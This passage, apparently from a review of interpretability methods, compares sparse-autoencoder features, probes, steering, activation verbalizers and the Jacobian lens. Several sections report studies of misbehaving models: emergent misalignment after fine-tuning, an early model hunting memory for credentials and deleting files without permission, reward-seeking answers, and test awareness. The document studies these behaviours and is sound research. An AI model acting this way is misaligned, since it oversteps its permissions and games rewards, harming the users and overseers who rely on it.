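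AxBench measured steering as well as detection. To steer with a feature, the researchers added its direction to the activations while the model responded to an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the response three separate scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

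| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It takes almost no computation, and it beat the sparse-autoencoder features at both tasks.

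The two rows for features differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. When they used 144 labelled examples instead of the published feature labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from the published labels. The dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the published labels led the researchers to a different one. Wu and colleagues note that these labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Still, 0.917 is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using the model's internals.

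Choosing features by example did not improve steering, and all the dictionary's scores were far below prompting and below the 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought this underestimated dictionaries. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", then kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. In several forums the features then did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but not that it will contain one for a concept chosen in advance.

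### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers often compare dictionaries using SAEBench, a public set of tests that includes detecting labelled concepts and editing facts. Méloux and colleagues had asked for controls with random model weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept a trained model and fixed parts of the dictionary at random values to see whether the scores would fall.

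Their main dictionaries had 73,728 features for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the features' directions stayed random and training adjusted only the encoder. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random and training adjusted only the thresholds and the features' directions.

| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
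| Detecting a concept with one feature (accuracy) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU dictionaries and the others are for BatchTopK. The detection test covers topics such as professions, languages and news categories, and guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". They then check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

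A random feature can detect a concept by luck because the test picks the best feature from a large dictionary. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the dot product of two random directions there is typically about 0.02. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest match to any given direction has a dot product of about 0.09 with it. Suppose that sports stories shift the activation by 12 units along one direction, and that activations otherwise vary by about 1 unit in every direction. A probe along that direction would be almost perfect. A typical random feature would register a shift of about 0.25 units and be right 55% of the time, but the best would register a shift of about 1 unit and be right 70% of the time.

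The editing test involves a similar choice, because training selects which feature strengths to swap. Many random directions can together substitute for one good feature, and the encoder can learn which ones to combine even when the directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder mostly does this, but they have not confirmed it.

The closest results came from a third version, in which directions could move during training but had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version explained 0.79 of the variance. Its labels let a language model predict which passages would activate a feature with 88% accuracy, against 90% for full training, and it matched or beat the fully trained dictionary at editing. But it is much less random than it sounds, because a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can turn until its dot product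 with the concept is 0.6, far more than the 0.09 that chance alone gives. The near-ties mostly show that small adjustments to many directions are enough for a good score. The fully random versions are a fairer control, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, though random directions made no difference to detection.

The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all for the most common concepts. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The task is hard because so many concepts are active in so few dimensions, but TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when every concept was equally common.

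Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests and don't conclude that dictionaries learn nothing. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that features separate labelled concepts more cleanly than the model's own neurons do, which is direct evidence that dictionaries learn something. But a detection score of 0.70 means little without a random dictionary's score for comparison.

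### Same word, different meaning

A feature that responds to a word whatever its meaning can pass many detection tests. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as "space" in outer space and in the space between someone's teeth. They checked whether the most active feature at the word was the same in both sentences, which it should be only if the meaning is the same.

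Among dictionaries for GPT-2 small, the older ReLU design did best overall, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers developed the newer two to reconstruct activations better. Deeper layers generally separated different meanings better, as we would expect if the model works out a word's sense gradually. Looking only at the strongest feature makes the test rather strict. A dictionary with a strong feature for the word "space" and weaker ones for its two senses would fail, though someone reading the whole list of active features could tell the senses apart.

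Readings can also change when the input's meaning hardly does. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that changing one input token can substantially alter which features are active in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, while the models' activations barely change. This matters most for monitoring, because the person writing the input may want to mislead the monitor.

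### Concepts nobody chose in advance

Nearly all these experiments start with a concept and measure how well a feature matches it. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong use for a dictionary. A dictionary can find concepts that nobody thought to look for because, unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples of them. Peng and colleagues find that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is given in advance, while the recent successes come from tasks where the method has to find it, such as discovering an unsuspected bias in a model's answers.

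The best evidence for this view among these studies comes from analysing text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B and used a dictionary of about 65,000 features to record which concepts came up in each one. To compare two collections, they looked for the features whose frequency differed most. They first tested this on film descriptions sorted by genre and answers written in different tones, where they already knew the true differences. A language model rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same and 0.5 for related. The average was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone.

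They then compared the answers that different chatbots gave to the same prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated made its answers to coding problems more formal and structured. Having a language model read the answers and propose differences used about 2 to 8 times as many tokens as comparing features. The gap was largest when comparing many models (3.5 million tokens against 25 to 28 million), because the features for each answer could be reused. These figures exclude training the dictionary, which already existed.

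The dictionary was also more dependable than a language model at finding odd combinations. The researchers hid ten texts, including Croatian text full of emojis and an explanation of baseball rules in slang, among 990 others. The features revealed the planted combinations, while the language model, asked to look for correlations, found some of them only occasionally when the texts were reshuffled.

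This is good evidence that a dictionary can suggest things worth checking. It is weaker evidence about reading a model's activations, because the features came from Llama and described Grok-4's text, not its activations. The method also relied on more than the dictionary, since the researchers had to rewrite the labels of the 200 top features before using them to compare models, and a language model checked each proposed difference against the answers. The researchers compared the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they chose for its low cost, so a stronger language model might narrow the gap in quality.

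Marks thinks the division into known and unknown concepts leaves out the most valuable case, in which people know what they are looking for but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might give the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts a human would believe. The two may always match in cases people can check, so a probe trained on those cases could learn either. Marks and his colleagues had earlier shown that people could use feature labels to find and remove gender features from a classifier of professions, without any examples that separated gender from profession. He concedes that deleting gendered words later did well on the same task. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting examples as they now put into interpretability.

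These results support the DeepMind team's advice to use a simpler method, such as a probe or a difference in means, to monitor a single known concept when good examples are available. A dictionary can still help find flaws in those examples, as it did at DeepMind. A feature's label is not enough to justify using it in a monitor. The feature may miss cases because of absorption, or because it covers only some forms of the concept, like the English-only living-room feature. "Being tested" may be closer to Marks's case, since tests tend to differ from ordinary use in many other ways. None of these experiments settles which method would work better for that concept.

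To use a probe on an open question, such as what has changed between two versions of a model, someone must first propose a concept. Researchers can find candidates in a dictionary's features, then collect labelled examples of the promising ones and train probes on those examples.

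## Changing a feature to see what the model does

Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle track a concept accurately and still have no function in the model. High strength does not rule this out. On the Kobe Bryant question and one other prompt, the correlation between a feature's strength and the effect of removing it was only 0.12.

A feature can be active without affecting the model's output, for several reasons. In our toy reading, bridge has a strength of 3 and past tense has a strength of 2. Suppose only one later neuron responds to the bridge direction, and it turns on only when bridge exceeds 5. The neuron stays off, so the model would write the same text without the bridge feature. In other cases, attention may never move the feature's information to the token where the model would use it, or another feature may already supply that information. To test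 whether the model uses a feature, researchers change its strength while the model runs and compare the outputs.

### Removing, clamping and adding

For an activation x and a feature with strength f and direction d, the three usual changes are:

removing (ablation): x − f·d

clamping to a chosen value c: x + (c − f)·d

adding a chosen amount α: x + α·d

If the activation is (3, 0.4, 2), removing the "bridge" feature gives (0, 0.4, 2), clamping it to 30 gives (30, 0.4, 2), and adding 30 to it gives (33, 0.4, 2). All three edits keep the reconstruction error of 0.4, so any change in the output comes from the feature. Clamping and adding are both forms of steering. Researchers usually steer at every token, including those where the feature would normally be inactive.

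The effect of clamping a feature depends on the value chosen. Templeton and colleagues typically had to use values outside the range they had observed, and usually tried between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum. They suspect such values were needed because related features normally activate together, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated forever. The useful range lies between the observed values and that extreme, and it differs from feature to feature, so researchers have to check that the text stays fluent as they raise the strength.

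Experiments that change a feature need a control, usually a random direction of the same length or a randomly chosen feature that is about as active. If the control has the same effect, the feature's label does not explain it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code

In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to 10 times its maximum activation. The model began to identify itself as the bridge. This supports the feature's label, because the researchers had written it from passages where the feature was active and then tested it in conversations where the feature would otherwise have been inactive. But the feature never reaches that strength naturally, so we can infer little from the result about what it does when somebody merely mentions the bridge.

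The experiments with the "code error" feature are more informative because they changed it in both directions. Clamping the feature to a high value on correct code made the model predict an error message. Clamping it to a negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. In one version of the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on small details of the wording. Simply damaging the model would be unlikely to produce such specific changes.

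Templeton and colleagues also compared features with directions they computed by subtracting the average activations on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. They used only one or two examples of each kind. These directions worked about as well as the features for two of the seven concepts and failed for the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy. The comparison favors features, because they chose concepts for which the feature was already known to work. In AxBench, which used far more examples per concept, the subtraction worked better than the features.

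### Persona features

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used steering to look for the features behind this previously unexplained behavior.

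Researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and measured each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most and added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. For each of the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then focused on the ten features with the strongest effects.

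The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Together, these results are much better evidence than steering in one direction, because the subtraction links the feature to behavior that the fine-tuned models already had. However, subtracting a fixed amount can do more than remove the feature. If the feature's strength is 3 and researchers subtract 30, they leave it at −27, which may counteract the behavior even if something else produced it.

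The features that increased most did not have the largest effects. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase. None of the nine features above it made the final list of ten, but one ranked 573rd did. The ten also had different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehavior, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behavior.

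Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models, which they fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. From the features whose activity had changed most, they picked 126 with plausible labels, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, and strengthened each one in the original model. The rates below are shares of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned but coherent:

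| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

Only about 20% of the features worked, even though all of them had suitable labels. Choosing features by label still worked better than choosing them at random. In a control that Vetter and colleagues report for three of the models, the average best rate was 2.2 to 4.6% for features chosen by label and 0.2% or less for 50 random features from the same pool. As in OpenAI's work, the size of a feature's increase did not predict its effect.

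In Gemma 3, steering with one feature caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so steering evidently does more than recreate the effects of fine-tuning. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently reduce it across the three kinds of advice. Strengthening a different Gemma 2 feature, labelled "polite uncertainty markers", cut misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 27.5% to 1.25%, but this doesn't mean that a lack of polite hedging had caused the misalignment.

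### Predicting a specific wrong answer

Misalignment is a broad outcome that many different changes might produce, so a stricter test is to predict the exact word a model will write after a change. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this test with groups of features in Gemma 2 2B.

They took the five strongest features at each token in every layer, and linked two features in neighboring layers if their strengths across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining linked features formed separate groups, and removing most of these groups barely affected the answer. On a question about China's capital, one important group related to China and another to capital cities.

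The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Removing the China group made its top answers the capitals of other countries, led by Madrid at 39%, evidently because the model no longer represented which country the question was about. Removing the capital group spread its probability over words such as "the", "China" and "Beijing", evidently because it no longer represented what the question was asking for.

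Deng and colleagues then removed one group and strengthened another. Replacing China with Nigeria changed "Beijing" to "Abuja", replacing the capital with the language gave "Chinese", and doing both gave "English", Nigeria's official language. Even the runners-up made sense. When they asked for China's language and swapped in Nigeria, the next most likely answers after "English" included Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, three other languages spoken there. Success rates depended heavily on the task:

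| Task | Swapping the country or word | Swapping the relation | Swapping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong evidence that the model uses these groups, because damage to the model is very unlikely to produce "Abuja". With verbs, switching the task to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked, so the success with countries does not extend to every kind of knowledge.

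A person who had only read the features could not have made these predictions. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a feature label that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland. Deng and colleagues identified the country groups partly by removing them and looking at the model's answers. But they used differently worded questions for the swaps, so the groups were not tied to one prompt.

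### Two opposite changes with the same result

Steering a feature up and down does not always have opposite effects. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it lacked. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. If the feature simply caused the behavior, strengthening it should have produced more searching.

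Moderately strengthening the feature suppressed the search, because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but the model never considered looking in memory and carried on with the task by ordinary means. The refusals appeared at strengths well below those that made the text incoherent, so damage to the model does not explain them. An experimenter who tried only one direction, or counted only searches and not refusals, would have misunderstood the feature.

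In some other episodes, a moderate increase produced more of the unwanted behavior and a larger one produced refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and a sense that it is bad, so that low strength makes the action more salient and high strength triggers a refusal through the negative association. As evidence, it cites the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature, which were all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The dot products of the top three were only about 0.13, which is more than chance would usually give in thousands of dimensions but leaves most of the feature's direction unexplained.

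Anthropic also steered with the emotion directions. Researchers get these directions, which are not dictionary features, by comparing activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. They took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before that action and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering.

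Adding directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model take destructive actions more often. Adding directions for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia, or for character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", made it take them less often. The likely reason is that the positive emotions made the model less likely to stop and think before acting, while the other directions made it more likely to. Anthropic had not expected calm to make the model more reckless, and it only tentatively compares the effect to the way people in a bad mood ruminate.

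The researchers then checked sessions they had not steered. On average, the directions for positive emotions were more active before a destructive action than before a pause to think in an otherwise similar session, and the directions for negative emotions and careful traits were less active. Steering shows that these directions can change the behavior, and this comparison shows that they also vary in the expected way without steering. The two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone, but the comparison is an average and does not identify the cause of any one deletion.

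These results may not hold for later versions of a model. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. It also found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity had shifted over that training and the effect of steering it. Vetter and colleagues found a similar lack of relationship in far smaller models.

### Why a clear label does not predict the effect

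A label describes when a feature is active, but the feature's effect depends on what later layers do with it. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to reasoning in a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. By inspecting passages and output words, they found 46 features for uncertainty, exploring alternatives or checking earlier steps. They then added each feature at twice its maximum strength while the model solved 500 mathematics problems.

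Nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference, and eight lowered it, by up to four points. One feature made the answers much shorter, though one might expect a feature for reflection to lengthen them. The best result on these problems was a rise from 93.2% to 95.4%. The researchers had used the same 500 problems to pick the promising features, so some of that gain may be luck.

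*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that clearly labelled features can have weak effects, or even effects opposite to those intended. To test how consistent a feature's effects are, the researchers removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts. Each time, they recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, then checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

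Hoang and colleagues examined 10,632 features, from three types of dictionary, that help the model name the country a city is in and for which they had enough data. Only 25 had one consistent effect. Depending on the dictionary, 14 to 36% had effects that varied in just a few ways, and most of the rest showed no clear pattern. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction, but the later layers respond to the whole activation, so the effect on the output depends on the context.

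This is a strict test, because it counts the scores of all tokens equally. A feature could reliably make "France" more likely and still fail because thousands of irrelevant scores moved differently each time. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small model. The result is a good reason to doubt that a feature has one fixed effect, but it doesn't show that steering towards a particular word can't work.

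A feature can be important to a task even if it doesn't favor the same tokens every time. For example, a feature that helps copy a word from earlier in the prompt should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another. Some features were active on nearly every example of a task like this. In one task, where the model had to learn which words went with which labels, removing nine such features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

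The model's weights partly explain this. When Liu and Deng removed features from the minority that raise the scores of a coherent group of tokens, the top token's score typically shifted by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. If the other scores stay the same, that changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2 to 1,200. Removing the comparison features shifted the same token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13.

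Many other features may work through attention instead. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's direction by the weights of the next attention layer to estimate how the feature changes which other tokens a token attends to, and how likely later tokens are to attend to that token. This influence is greatest in the middle layers, where researchers most often take readings. Such a feature may have a clear label but mainly change which other information reaches the answer.

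### What caused the original answer?

Strengthening a feature shows that its direction can change what the model does, but not that the feature had any influence before the change. In our toy example, the later neuron turns on only when bridge exceeds 5. Clamping bridge to 30 turns the neuron on and may fill the output with mentions of bridges, but at its original strength of 3 the feature had no effect.

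Removing a feature from its original context, where it was active at its original strength, is a better test of whether it contributed to the model's response. Suppose a model refuses a request in 90 of 100 attempts while features for "dangerous chemical" and "being tested" are both active. If removing "being tested" leaves 88 refusals and removing "dangerous chemical" leaves 20, the chemical feature probably contributed to most of the refusals, provided that removing comparable features has no such effect and the answers remain fluent. If strengthening "being tested" raised the number to 100, that would only show that the feature can cause refusals.

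Even so, the 88 refusals would not prove that the model's recognition of a test was irrelevant. If either concept were enough for a refusal, removing one would change little while the other remained, so the evaluator would also have to remove both together. Removing a feature also takes away only one direction, which may be only part of how the model represents the concept. After the general test feature is removed, the idea of a test might remain in a narrower feature, because of absorption, or in the reconstruction error.

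## Other instruments applied to the same activations

When a dictionary misses part of a concept, an instrument that works differently is less likely to miss the same part. Three alternatives to dictionaries attracted attention in 2026: having a language model describe an activation in prose, using a lens to list the words a model is close to outputting, and reading neurons directly.

The value of a second instrument depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a model represents the concept of being tested at 5% of tokens, and each instrument correctly flags 80% of those tokens and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A flag from one instrument is then right about 30% of the time. When both instruments flag a token, the figure rises to 77% if their errors are independent, but stays at 30% if they err on exactly the same tokens.

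All of these instruments can pick up what a text is about, so agreement between two of them on "bridges" in an article about bridges is weak evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when the concept isn't apparent from the text, as with a rhyme the model has not yet written. Even then, only an intervention can show that the model uses the information.

### Describing an activation in prose

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by requiring the description to contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

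Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. The first is the verbalizer. It gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer the activation came from. It sees only the description and turns it back into a list of numbers. The loss is

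|h − R(z)|²,

where h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's output. If one description leads to an error of 0.3 and another to 0.5, reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first. Meanwhile, ordinary training brings the reconstructor's output closer to the original activation.

This loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these summaries. After this training, the pair explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80%.

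The descriptions also became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers on three Claude models, and scores rose on all of them as training progressed, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they measure progress in training, not whether a verbalizer is needed.

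Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in what the words mean, rather than in a private code that the two copies might have developed.

A more serious fault is that the verbalizer often makes false claims about the text. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. These checks cover only claims about the text, and nobody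 can check claims about the model's internal reasoning in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that dictionary features generally supported the descriptions. However, features are a coarse check, because a feature for Korean history fits a description equally well whether the description names the right king or the wrong one.

The agreement is more convincing in a case where Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a code tool. The answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. An attribution graph built from dictionary features supported this account, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. The problem did not state the answer, so neither instrument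 was just repeating the text.

Evidence from outside the activations, such as training data, can be even stronger because it can't share the verbalizer's errors. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

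The reconstructor also lets researchers intervene on the model by editing prose. They change a description, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's real activation. In one experiment, they edited the description at the line break in a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match. Opus 4.6 dropped the rabbit, and the edit succeeded in about half the attempts. However, the edit may have just given the model a general push towards the word "mouse". In a second experiment, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't name a number to give. The model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, though, and did not appear to replicate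 on Anthropic's public service.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a question about an activation, such as which language the text is in. This is convenient, but the question can give away the answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can guess from the question, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without that cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers further as oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. Starting instead from a model trained to reproduce the text before an activation took less compute and often worked as well.

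The main practical obstacle is the amount of compute required. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation from one layer of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and on their evaluations of unspoken test awareness they sampled 50 tokens per transcript. On one of these evaluations, the verbalizer flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written remarks did. Sampling accounts for part of this, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark showed no sign of it.

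### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens identifies which words an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. It does not need a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A small change to an activation in a middle layer produces small changes in the last layer, at the same token and at every later one. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results, which gives one table J for each layer:

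J = average of ∂(last-layer activation at token t′) / ∂(activation at token t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J·h))

W is the model's table of output weights, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts the resulting token scores to probabilities. The reading is the list of tokens with the highest scores.

The averaging matters because a single prompt mixes a concept's general tendency with whatever the model is doing in that prompt. Suppose one unit of "bridge" changes the score of the word "bridge" by 2, 1 and 0 in three contexts, and the score of "toll" by 3, −2 and −1. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens lists "bridge" and leaves out "toll". An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies W directly, which works well only in late layers. Another, the tuned lens, fits its tables to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer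 instead of the intermediate steps.

The lens is built from effects on output, so it must have some connection with the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the connection goes further by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and swapping its direction for that of "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

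They then obtained concept directions without the lens, by recording activations on prompts of the form "Tell me about X", and split each direction into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance, but swapping it succeeded on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So the part of a concept that the model can report is small, and the lens captures much of it.

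The evidence about reasoning involves words that the model never writes. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, so the "ant" swap was not simply inserting the answer 6.

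The lens also showed a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", it showed "fight" as the model began the next line, and replacing this with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light". Lindsey and colleagues had already found planned rhymes with features, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found them with a verbalizer. The studies used different models and not always the same poem, so they don't confirm one another's readings of a particular activation. But the three methods have different weaknesses and each result was backed by an intervention, so together the results are good evidence that these models plan rhymes.

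A word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often as in the other two tasks.

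The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model had been tracking the width in some form that the lens does not show, so the absence of a piece of information from the lens is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

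Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens picks out something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, this is a small shared store that many brain processes can read, and one theory holds that its contents are what we can consciously report. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on multi-step questions close to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. About 25 lens directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10% of an activation's variance. The analogy is incomplete because a transformer has no loops within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and their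 questions prompted some of the later experiments.

The workspace matters less than the other 90% for reading a model's concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of dictionary features point along lens directions, and that the rest are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. Someone looking for a model's unspoken reasoning could treat this as a filter that removes the least interesting features. However, the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept whose name takes several tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

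### The return to neurons

Cammarata's argument for reading neurons directly starts from image models, where the idea of superposition gained much of its support. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, so the feature was not stored there. He also retrained the network with a more modern architecture, keeping the size and data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

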